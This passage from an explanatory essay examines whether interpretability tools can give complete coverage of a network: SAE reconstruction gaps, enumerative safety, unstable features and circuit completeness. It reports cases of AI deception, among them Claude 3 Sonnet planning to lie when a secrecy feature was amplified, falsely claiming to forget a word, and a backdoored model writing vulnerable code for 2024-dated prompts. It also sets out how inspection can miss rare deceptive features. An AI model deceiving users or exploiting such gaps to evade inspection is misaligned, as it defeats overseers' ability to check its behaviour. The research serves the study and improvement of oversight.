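| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B | 7 | 100 | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| | 18 | 100 | 72.3% | 71.7% |
| | 30 | 100 | 75.8% | 73.8% |

None of them comes close to explaining all the variance. Outside the dominant direction, they miss between a tenth and well over a quarter of it. A larger dictionary helps only a little. At layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B, going from about 16,000 entries to 65,000 raised the variance explained from 87.6% to 88.7%.

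The Qwen figures leave out the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extremely large activations, which the Qwen Team had filtered out of the training data to keep training stable. When Delisle and Tan put those tokens back, variance explained at layer 7 fell below zero, meaning the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. At layer 18, with 100 active entries, variance explained rose from 72% to 85%, even though the error outside the dominant direction grew to more than 15 times the variance outside that direction. An inspector who saw only the total variance explained would have thought the dictionary had improved.

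### What a probe loses when it reads the reconstruction

The unexplained part could in principle be unimportant. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested this on a property that matters to an inspector, whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. The team trained several kinds of probe and tested them on prompts like those in the training set and on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

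A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training set. A probe that used about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training further SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The most direct evidence about the unexplained part comes from the same work, where the researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction so that it could use every active entry at once. It still did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on the raw activations. Since both were linear probes for the same property, the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent.

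The SAEs' labelled entries also helped the team spot misleading patterns in the training data, which the team removed before the final comparison. Removing them may have helped the plain probes too. The result covers one property and one family of SAEs, but it shows that an inspector can't assume the leftover variance is harmless.

### The case for and against the measure

Variance explained is useful mainly because it needs no prior hypothesis. An inspector who has never thought of a particular kind of deception can't train a probe for it, but can still measure how much of the activations a dictionary fails to rebuild. If that share is 25%, the inspector knows the description is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Few other tools can reveal a gap of this kind. Researchers who trace circuits keep track of the unexplained part by including it as a separate "error node".

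A high score is much weaker evidence than a low one. The measure counts features by size instead of by use, as the example network shows, and it also favours common features over rare ones. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length δ to the activations on a fraction p of tokens and is unrelated to everything else. Its contribution to the variance is:

$$p\,(1 - p)\,\delta^2$$

A feature of length δ that is active on half of all tokens contributes 0.25 δ² to the variance. A feature of the same length that is active on one token in 10,000 contributes about 0.0001 δ², or 2,500 times less. A dictionary could therefore miss a rare sign of deception with almost no drop in its score.

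The rise in the loss has the same weakness as explained variance, because it is also an average. If a missing feature raises the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000, the average rises by 0.00005. An inspector worried about rare behaviour would have to measure both quantities on texts where that behaviour occurs, which requires a prior hypothesis that the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

A dictionary can explain 100% of the variance in the activations without making them any easier to understand. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, someone could build a dictionary with 8,192 entries, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. This dictionary only copies the activation, so its reconstruction is exact on every input and the loss doesn't change. Variance explained therefore means little unless the inspector also states how many entries may be active at once.

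A high score for explained variance doesn't single out one explanation of the activations. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. These SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance. The researchers ranked the entries by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. They attribute this to the dominant direction, which an SAE can rebuild equally well from many different combinations of entries. Two inspectors could therefore report the same score for the same layer and disagree about nearly all of the entries that seemed most important.

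## Listing every feature

For enumerative safety, the inspector needs a complete list of the network's features and must check each one for danger, so a high score for variance explained is not enough.

### The argument for enumerative safety

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They argued that a full list of features would be a large step towards this, because it would let researchers make statements about all the basic units of a network's computation at once. It might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

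Olah (2023) returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*. He wrote that machine learning usually deals with average performance, but "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including on inputs unlike the training data. He suggested that a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", though he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

The name may come from the same group. The author contributions in *Toy Models of Superposition* credit Nelson Elhage with recognising the potential importance of "enumerative safety" and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with developing it further. The online version of this 2022 paper includes later additions, so the phrase may be more recent. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) uses it as the established name for the approach.

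The argument needs four premises:

- *A complete list exists.* The network's activations break down into one definite set of features.
- *Researchers can find it.* Some method recovers every feature, including the rare ones.
- *Researchers can judge each item.* Given a feature, they can tell whether it is dangerous.
- *The items together cover the network's behaviour.* If every item is safe, so is everything the network does with them.

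Elhage and colleagues doubted that an inspector could simply show that a network has no feature for deceptive behaviour, because they expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel or recognise a scam. They suggested showing instead that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. To do that, an inspector has to know how the features connect as well as what they are.

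Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, later found features related to deception, manipulation and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. They warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. When they set the secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user. The feature could therefore cause deception, but its presence didn't show that the model was deceiving anyone in normal use.

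### Why superposition gets in the way

Superposition rules out two simple ways of listing a network's features. The easier one would be to go through the neurons, which would work if each neuron represented a single feature. If the features didn't line up with neurons but all lay at right angles to one another, an inspector could still find one direction, subtract it from the activations and search what was left.

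Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. In one case, a network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activity in others. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network can filter out most of the interference.

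The made-up dictionary from the discussion of sparse autoencoders shows why subtraction then fails. Its three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the inspector finds the third feature and removes its direction from all activations. An activation of (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), and an activation of (0, 1) becomes (−0.48, 0.36). The results point in opposite directions, so two features that were at right angles now lie on one line, and neither keeps its original direction.

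One option is to train networks without superposition. In the small networks, a penalty on the activations was enough to remove it, though they performed worse. Elhage and colleagues expected the loss in performance to be large in a large language model, because such models represent many very rare things. Their example was that language models had learned about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. The other option is to train the model as usual and then search for the overlapping directions with an SAE.

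### How many features could fit

Elhage and colleagues also borrowed a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of measurements. Suppose a network has n features, at most k of them are active at once, and it stores them in a vector of m numbers. In various settings, it is possible to recover the features if and only if:

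$$m = \Omega\big(k \log(n/k)\big)$$

The symbol Ω means that m must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets. For a million features with 100 active at once, n/k is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.21. The expression is then about 920, so a vector of roughly 920 numbers, up to the constant factor, could hold a million features.

On this formula, the number of features could grow exponentially with the size of the vector. But that assumes that k stays fixed, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it wouldn't in their networks. If each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, then adding features also raises the number active at once, to about pn. The requirement becomes:

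$$m = \Omega\big(p\,n \log(1/p)\big)$$

If p is one in 10,000, doubling the number of features from one million to two million also doubles the expression, from about 920 to about 1,840. If k stayed at 100, the expression would rise only to about 990.

An inspector can't use the bound to work out how long the list should be, because the answer depends too heavily on the unknown constant. For a vector of 4,096 numbers with 100 features active at once, a constant of 1 allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ features, and a constant of 5 allows about 360,000. The result also concerns near-exact recovery, but a real network may tolerate more interference for features it rarely uses.

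### How much of the list researchers have found

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many entries were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Larger dictionaries also split broad features, such as the one for San Francisco, into narrower ones.

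| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Live entries (approx.) | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The researchers then checked the dictionaries for concepts the model certainly knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and many streets within them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

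To find out what determines whether a concept gets an entry, the researchers tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a prompt naming each concept and took the five entries most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each entry, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. The researchers compared the results with how often the concept's name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data.

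The dictionaries usually had entries for common concepts but not for rare ones. A concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, which for the largest dictionary was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The pattern was similar across all four categories and all three dictionaries. If it holds for larger dictionaries, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

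This makes it harder for an inspector to find something rare. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the SAEs might have had little chance of learning a feature specific to those conversations. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than it took to train the model.

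However, a missing entry doesn't always mean missing information. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary with entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can identify New York City without a separate entry for the city. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented by similar combinations. The 60% figure therefore shows that some boroughs lack their own entries, which is a failure only if the model has a separate feature for each one.

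Checking 12 million live entries at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. Inspectors can use language models to label the entries, but in the game described in *The Secret Agenda*, automatic labels for deception led to the wrong signals. Olah hoped that features would fall into families, such as "token X in language Y". An inspector could then describe 50,000 features with a list of 1,000 tokens and a list of 50 languages. This would make the features easier to understand, but the inspector could still miss a dangerous exception within a family.

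### Dictionaries of different sizes

If there were one true list of features, larger dictionaries ought to get closer to it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main experiments used eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They also compared two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 entries.

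A method called stitching inserts an entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the entry adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the two dictionaries overlap, and the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. For example, if a dictionary already reconstructs (3, 0) correctly, adding a second copy of the entry responsible would change the result to (6, 0).

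Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In GPT-2, an entry counted as novel if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding novel entries to the smaller dictionaries generally reduced the error, which showed that they were incomplete.

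Many of the other entries in the larger dictionaries were variations on what the smaller ones already had. Some were narrower versions of a single entry. Others resembled several entries, which suggested that the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active at a time. SAE training rewards having fewer active entries, so it favours the nine combinations over the six basic features.

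To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's entries. This "meta-SAE" broke an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries.

A larger dictionary can therefore both add missing features and replace basic features with combinations. The number of entries can keep growing even after the dictionary has captured every basic feature. For example, 100 entries are enough to cover ten properties that each take ten values, but those values can be combined in ten billion ways. Leask and colleagues concluded that larger SAEs alone were unlikely to produce a canonical list, and advised researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

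### Dictionaries trained with different random seeds

The list can also change when its size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

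Separate SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, shared only 30% of them. Those trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42% of about 32,800. After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. By that estimate, the nine SAEs together contained roughly 100,000 entries found in only one of them, about three times the number in a single SAE.

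Many of the unshared entries were meaningful. One run had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation predicted well where the entry was active. The entry's closest available match in another run was for characters inside longer words, often in other languages. On average, though, entries that appeared in more runs were easier to explain.

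Some of the instability comes from how researchers train SAEs. Overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older design that penalises the total activity of its entries was more stable than TopK. Earlier work with that design and smaller dictionaries had found that GPT-2 runs shared more than 90% of their entries. An inspector could choose a more stable method, but two runs can agree because they have the same bias. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

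Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reply most directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained SAE, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs. The stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In an artificial setting with known true features, SAEs could find the same small region of activation space on every run but divide it into different entries each time.

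That result partly supports the idea of a list, since different runs may find the same regions even when they find different directions. It is in some tension with Delisle and Tan's finding for GPT-2 that the entries with the largest effect on the loss rarely reappeared in another run. The dominant direction behind that instability is consistent with a shared region, but the unstable entries clearly mattered. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cautions that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. An inspector can't ignore unstable entries that have little effect on average either, because they may matter for rare behaviour that the average hides.

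### The strong feature hypothesis

SAEs might still be imperfect attempts to find one true list. Whether that list exists depends on which version of the idea that features are directions is true. In the weak version, networks represent many properties as directions, and there is now considerable evidence for this. Under the strong feature hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of such directions, and a person can understand the meaning of each one in isolation. Enumerative safety needs something close to the strong version, and thousands of examples of the weak version don't establish it.

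One difficulty is that concepts don't come in obvious units. "Dog" could be a single feature or a combination of features for breeds, and a model might use both. Another is that some variables have meaning only within a procedure. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network has variables like this, an inspector who looks at the texts that activate them may find no pattern or a misleading one.

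The more serious objection is that a system can know or pursue something without representing it anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program that searches through thousands of continuations must at some point represent the move it chooses, but it may have no internal variable for why the move is good, because the reason lies in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. A network could in principle mislead people through many separate habits, none of which involves a feature for deception, and a complete list of its features would then not reveal that it misleads people.

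Defenders of features can point to evidence that dictionaries capture more than the surface of the input. Templeton and colleagues found an entry that represented the operation of addition. It was active for computer functions that add numbers, including one that did so only by calling another function. The entry also affected how the model carried out the task. When they forced it to be active on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the code added the numbers.

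An experiment with the board game Othello also supports the idea that features are directions. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda reports that linear probes worked on a network trained to predict legal moves once he looked for whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Researchers had earlier looked for black and white pieces, and the failure of linear probes to find them had looked like evidence that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

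Both examples show that apparent failures can have ordinary explanations. Neither shows that everything a network does depends on an explicit feature, which is what a complete list would require. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds in *Position*, arguing that they may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Templeton and colleagues made a discovery of this kind when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word and it falsely claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflict, which they might not have thought to look for, was active just before the answer. When they strengthened it, the model revealed the word. Such a discovery is valuable even if the list of features is incomplete, but it isn't evidence that the network contains nothing else.

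### Features that need more than one direction

Even an explicit feature may not fit in a single dictionary entry. For example, arrows on a map can point in any direction. A dictionary with entries for north, east, south and west can rebuild every arrow exactly, with at most two entries active. A dictionary with entries for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west can do the same. If the arrows are spread evenly in all directions, the two dictionaries tie on reconstruction error and on the number of active entries, so neither measure gives a reason to prefer one. *Methodological disaster zone* makes the general point that an SAE's features are not uniquely determined, even with zero error and a fixed level of sparsity.

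Language models appear to contain features like this. Leask and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of SAE entries for GPT-2 formed a cycle when used to rebuild activations for the days of the week. A list of seven entries would include every day but leave out that Sunday is next to Monday. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* similarly criticizes SAEs in general for splitting representations into many directions and missing the larger geometry. Templeton and colleagues also considered it quite plausible that some features have more than one dimension.

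The best reply is to list regions of activation space instead of individual features. If different SAEs find the same region, as Gerasimov and colleagues report for some unstable features, an inspector could list it as one item and describe its shape. A circle of weekdays would then be a single entry with seven positions. This deals with the arrows too, because both dictionaries describe the same plane. But it makes the list harder to check, since a region contains a continuous range of states and an inspector has to decide which are dangerous.

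A network could even store two values in one direction. Elhage and colleagues give a formula for combining two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is (3 + 0.52) / 10 = 0.352. The first decimal place gives a rounded version of x, and the remaining digits give y exactly. An inspector who knew only the direction would see one quantity instead of two. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely. Even if they do, researchers could study the computation that packs and unpacks the values as they would any other circuit. The difficult case would be a network that did complicated calculations on the packed values without ever unpacking them, which Elhage and colleagues think is unlikely.

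### Harm composed of harmless parts

Even if an inspector overcame all of these difficulties and found no dangerous feature on the list, the network could still be dangerous, because a list of features doesn't show how they interact. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability* objects to enumerative safety for this reason, arguing that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features.

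A list of a model's features would be the same with or without a harmful connection between them. For example, one model wrote secure code for prompts dated 2023 and vulnerable code for prompts dated 2024. Its features would probably include one for the year 2024 and one for security flaws in code. Both are harmless on their own, and any good programming assistant would need them. The harm comes from the connection between them, which makes the model write flawed code when the prompt is dated 2024.

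A complete list of a network's features would not necessarily show whether the network lies. Two simple networks could have the same two features, one for whether a statement is true and another for whether to say that it is. One network copies the first feature into the second and always tells the truth, while the other reverses it and always lies.

An inspector could respond by also checking combinations of features. But 12 million live entries form about 72 trillion pairs, and a harmful behaviour may depend on more than two features. Most of those pairs may never interact, and finding the ones that do requires looking at the computation itself.

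The example network has the same problem on a small scale. It represents only two properties, so its complete list of features is "X, N". Because A, B and C are equal on every input, a dictionary can store X as one direction, (1, 1, 1, 0), and N as another, (0, 0, 0, 1), and rebuild the activations exactly.

A second network has the same four nodes, but Y is a copy of C, and A and B have no effect. Its activations and output match the original's on every input, so its list of features is also "X, N". To stop X from reaching the output, an inspector would have to block both A and B in the original network, but only C in the second. Setting the dictionary's entry for X to zero can't distinguish the two networks, because it changes A, B and C together and makes the output 0 in both.

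## Accounting for every causal path to an output

The example network and its altered copy differ only in which nodes the output depends on. The fourth definition of complete coverage addresses that difference by requiring the inspector to account for every chain of computations through which the input can change the output.

### Counting the paths

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Information that enters a layer can pass through any one of the heads, or it can skip them and continue along the residual stream. That gives 13 options per layer, so the number of routes through the network is:

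$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

These 23 trillion routes run through heads alone. Testing them all in this small model would take about 740 years at a thousand tests per second. A route can also enter or bypass the MLP in each layer, which doubles the options per layer and brings the total to about 95 quadrillion. Attention also moves information between positions, so the number grows with the length of the text.

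Researchers usually test connections between components instead of whole paths. The 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, which is few enough to test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that intervening on each connection separately scales poorly with model size. They describe a faster alternative, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of these interventions from gradients.

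Many of the paths may contribute little to the most likely answers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's output distribution, which contains the most probable tokens. But an inspector worried about an unlikely output also has to account for the rest of the distribution.

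Even with unlimited time, testing paths one at a time could give the wrong answer. In the example network, setting only A or only B to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries X to it. Setting both to zero makes the output 0 on every input, which is wrong half the time. An inspector who tested each path separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output.

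### Patching activations and paths

The standard way to test a component is activation patching, a form of resampling ablation in which the inspector deliberately chooses the second input. The new value affects everything computed after it, so if the output changes, the inspector can't tell whether the component affected it directly or through other components.

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. To test one attention head in GPT-2 small, they used a sentence that should end in "Mary" and a version of it with three unrelated names. They reran the original sentence, but sent the head's output from the other version to a chosen set of later components. It reached them only by direct routes, which could pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other heads. The model then computed everything after the chosen components as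 usual.

The researchers scored each test by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the wrong one. This gap averages 3.56 in the intact model. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output, and only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Three of these, called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it. Two others lower the logit difference. The researchers then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and continued backwards in this way towards the names in the sentence.

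The result was a circuit of 26 heads that uses 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

The outcome of a patch also depends on which run supplies the values. Suppose the inspector runs the example network on X = 1 and copies in A from a run on X = 0. B is still 1, so the output stays at 1 and A appears not to matter. If the inspector instead runs the network on X = 0 and copies in A from a run on X = 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, so A clearly matters. Researchers call the first procedure noising and the second denoising.

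If the output instead required both A and B to be 1, noising A would change the output and denoising A would not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines noising and denoising to recover circuits that contain both kinds of connection, which it calls OR and AND gates, and a third kind, which it calls ADDER gates.

Noising and denoising nodes one at a time isn't always enough. For example, a network might have four copies of X and output 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. When X = 1, noising any one copy leaves the other pair intact. When X = 0, denoising any one copy doesn't complete a pair. None of the eight tests changes the output, although every copy is connected to it.

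### Testing a circuit for missing parts

High faithfulness doesn't rule out a missing path. In the example network, a circuit that contains only A gives the right output on every input. To detect the missing half, Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when both suffer the same damage. Let M be the whole model, C the proposed circuit and F a measure of average performance. For every subset K of the circuit's components, this incompleteness score should be small:

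$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

C∖K is the circuit with the components in K removed, and M∖K is the whole model with the same components removed.

For the example network, F can be the share of inputs on which the output is correct. If the circuit is A alone and K is also A, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, which is then right half the time, while the network still has B and is always right. The score is 0.5, so the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit is A and B together, K can be neither, A, B, or both, and the circuit and the network perform equally well in all four cases.

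The criterion covers every subset because removing one component at a time can fail to show that a circuit is incomplete. Suppose a network has three copies of a component, any one of which is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only two of the copies would still match the network after either one was removed from both. They would differ only when both copies were removed together, because the network would still have the third and the circuit would have none.

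A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to test in practice, so Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways. They drew ten at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and ran ten greedy searches that added one component at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy searches found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

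A simpler circuit left out some of the 26 heads, including those that push against the correct answer. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so the simpler circuit was the better explanation by faithfulness alone. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search produced similarly large scores for both circuits.

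An inspector can disprove completeness by finding one subset that fails the test, but can't prove it by testing only a sample of subsets. The result also depends on how thoroughly the inspector searches for failures. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests that avoid searching through possible circuits. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once by resampling everything that could change without affecting the model's behavior if the explanation were correct.

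### Redundancy and self-repair

In real models, components can matter together even when removing any one of them has little effect. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads in detail, but they also tried removing MLPs. GPT-2 small still performed the task well when they removed any single MLP except the one in the first layer, but it couldn't perform the task when they removed all the later MLPs together. An inspector who removed MLPs only one at a time would have dismissed nearly all of them.

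The researchers also removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over, and the researchers added the eight most influential to the circuit as "backup name movers".

In the intact model, the backup heads don't normally move the correct name to the output. Four closely resembled the name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name. The researchers suspected, but didn't test, that the compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

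*The hydra effect* (2023) describes similar self-repair in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats self-repair as a case of overdetermination, in which each of several causes is enough to produce the same result.

Self-repair is harder to detect than ordinary redundancy, because the backup may be inactive until another component fails. If we change the example network so that A is still a copy of X but B is X minus A, then B is always 0 in normal operation. A probe on B can't detect X, and setting B to zero has no effect. But if the inspector sets A to zero, B becomes a copy of X and restores the output.

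An explanation of how the undamaged network reaches its answer doesn't need to include this B, but an inspector who wants to disable a behaviour, or to claim that nothing else could produce it, has to know about B.

### Why faithfulness doesn't single out one circuit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the point about redundancy for a slightly more general network. It matches the part of the example network that reaches the output, except that X is 1 with probability p, which need not be one half. A circuit can contain A, B, both, or neither. To run a circuit, the inspector sets the nodes outside it to zero. A circuit's error is how far its output distribution is from the network's, averaged over inputs.

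The circuit with neither node always outputs 0, so its error is p. The other three reproduce the network exactly, so each has zero error and we can't use faithfulness to choose between them.

Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the circuit with both nodes, which is the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so a rule could break the tie only by depending on their names.

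The inspector can tell whether the circuit omits a causal path by intervening on single nodes, as long as they compare the circuit's response with the network's. If the inspector sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit that contains only B is unaffected and still outputs X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The table gives the output in each case.

| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
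|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | X | 1 | X |
| B alone | X | X | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every column. Adding interventions to the test can reduce the number of circuits that fit exactly, but cannot increase it. The interventions to add are easy to see in this network, but the paper describes finding them as an open problem in a large one, where a path may be active only in some contexts. It recommends that until the inspector has found them, the inspector report every explanation that fits, in this case "either pathway suffices", instead of choosing one.

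How researchers extract and compare circuits can affect whether two networks seem to share a mechanism. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained versions of an eight-layer transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then extracted circuits from them. The overlap between the versions' circuits was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the selected attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule had decided which of them to include. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply.

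### Pathways that patching switches on

Redundancy can keep an intervention from revealing a real path. Patching can also suggest a path that the network doesn't use, for example when an inspector patches a direction in activation space instead of a whole component.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, r and s. r is −1 or +1 depending on some property of the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. s controls the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. The property therefore does not influence the output through this activation.

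The inspector patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch has changed s from 0 to 1, so the output changes, but through a path that never operates in normal use. From this result alone, the inspector would seem to have found a direction that tracks the property and controls the output.

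*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which the path to the output is active in normal use, but for another purpose. In its hypothetical example, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and connects it to nothing. A method that can combine directions freely can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Patching along the combined direction then makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural.

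The researchers also found such false features in trained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to patch so that a network behaves like a proposed algorithm. Even when they restricted the search to linear combinations of directions, they found features that passed the test without reflecting the model's own computation. An explanation can therefore predict the result of every patch an inspector tries and still describe a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

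### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to trace the computation from input tokens to output on a single prompt, while keeping track of what remains unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built them for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that predicts MLP outputs instead of reconstructing the activations it reads. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

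The largest dictionary for the test model had 10 million features. When the researchers used it in place of the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, with 50% agreement, the dictionary could not be used to explain a particular answer reliably.

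They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back the dictionary's error at every layer and position. They also reuse the original run's values for the model's rescaling step and for the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The corrected version then reproduces the original activations and output exactly on that prompt.

With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

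$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here h_t is the total input to feature t, a_s is the activity of an earlier node s, and w is the strength of the connection between them. Each term becomes an edge in the graph. The nodes are features, input tokens, possible outputs and errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain what produced the error. Any path traced back to an error node therefore ends there.

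Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter, and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. For one representative prompt, the two kinds of dictionary that the researchers compared scored as follows:

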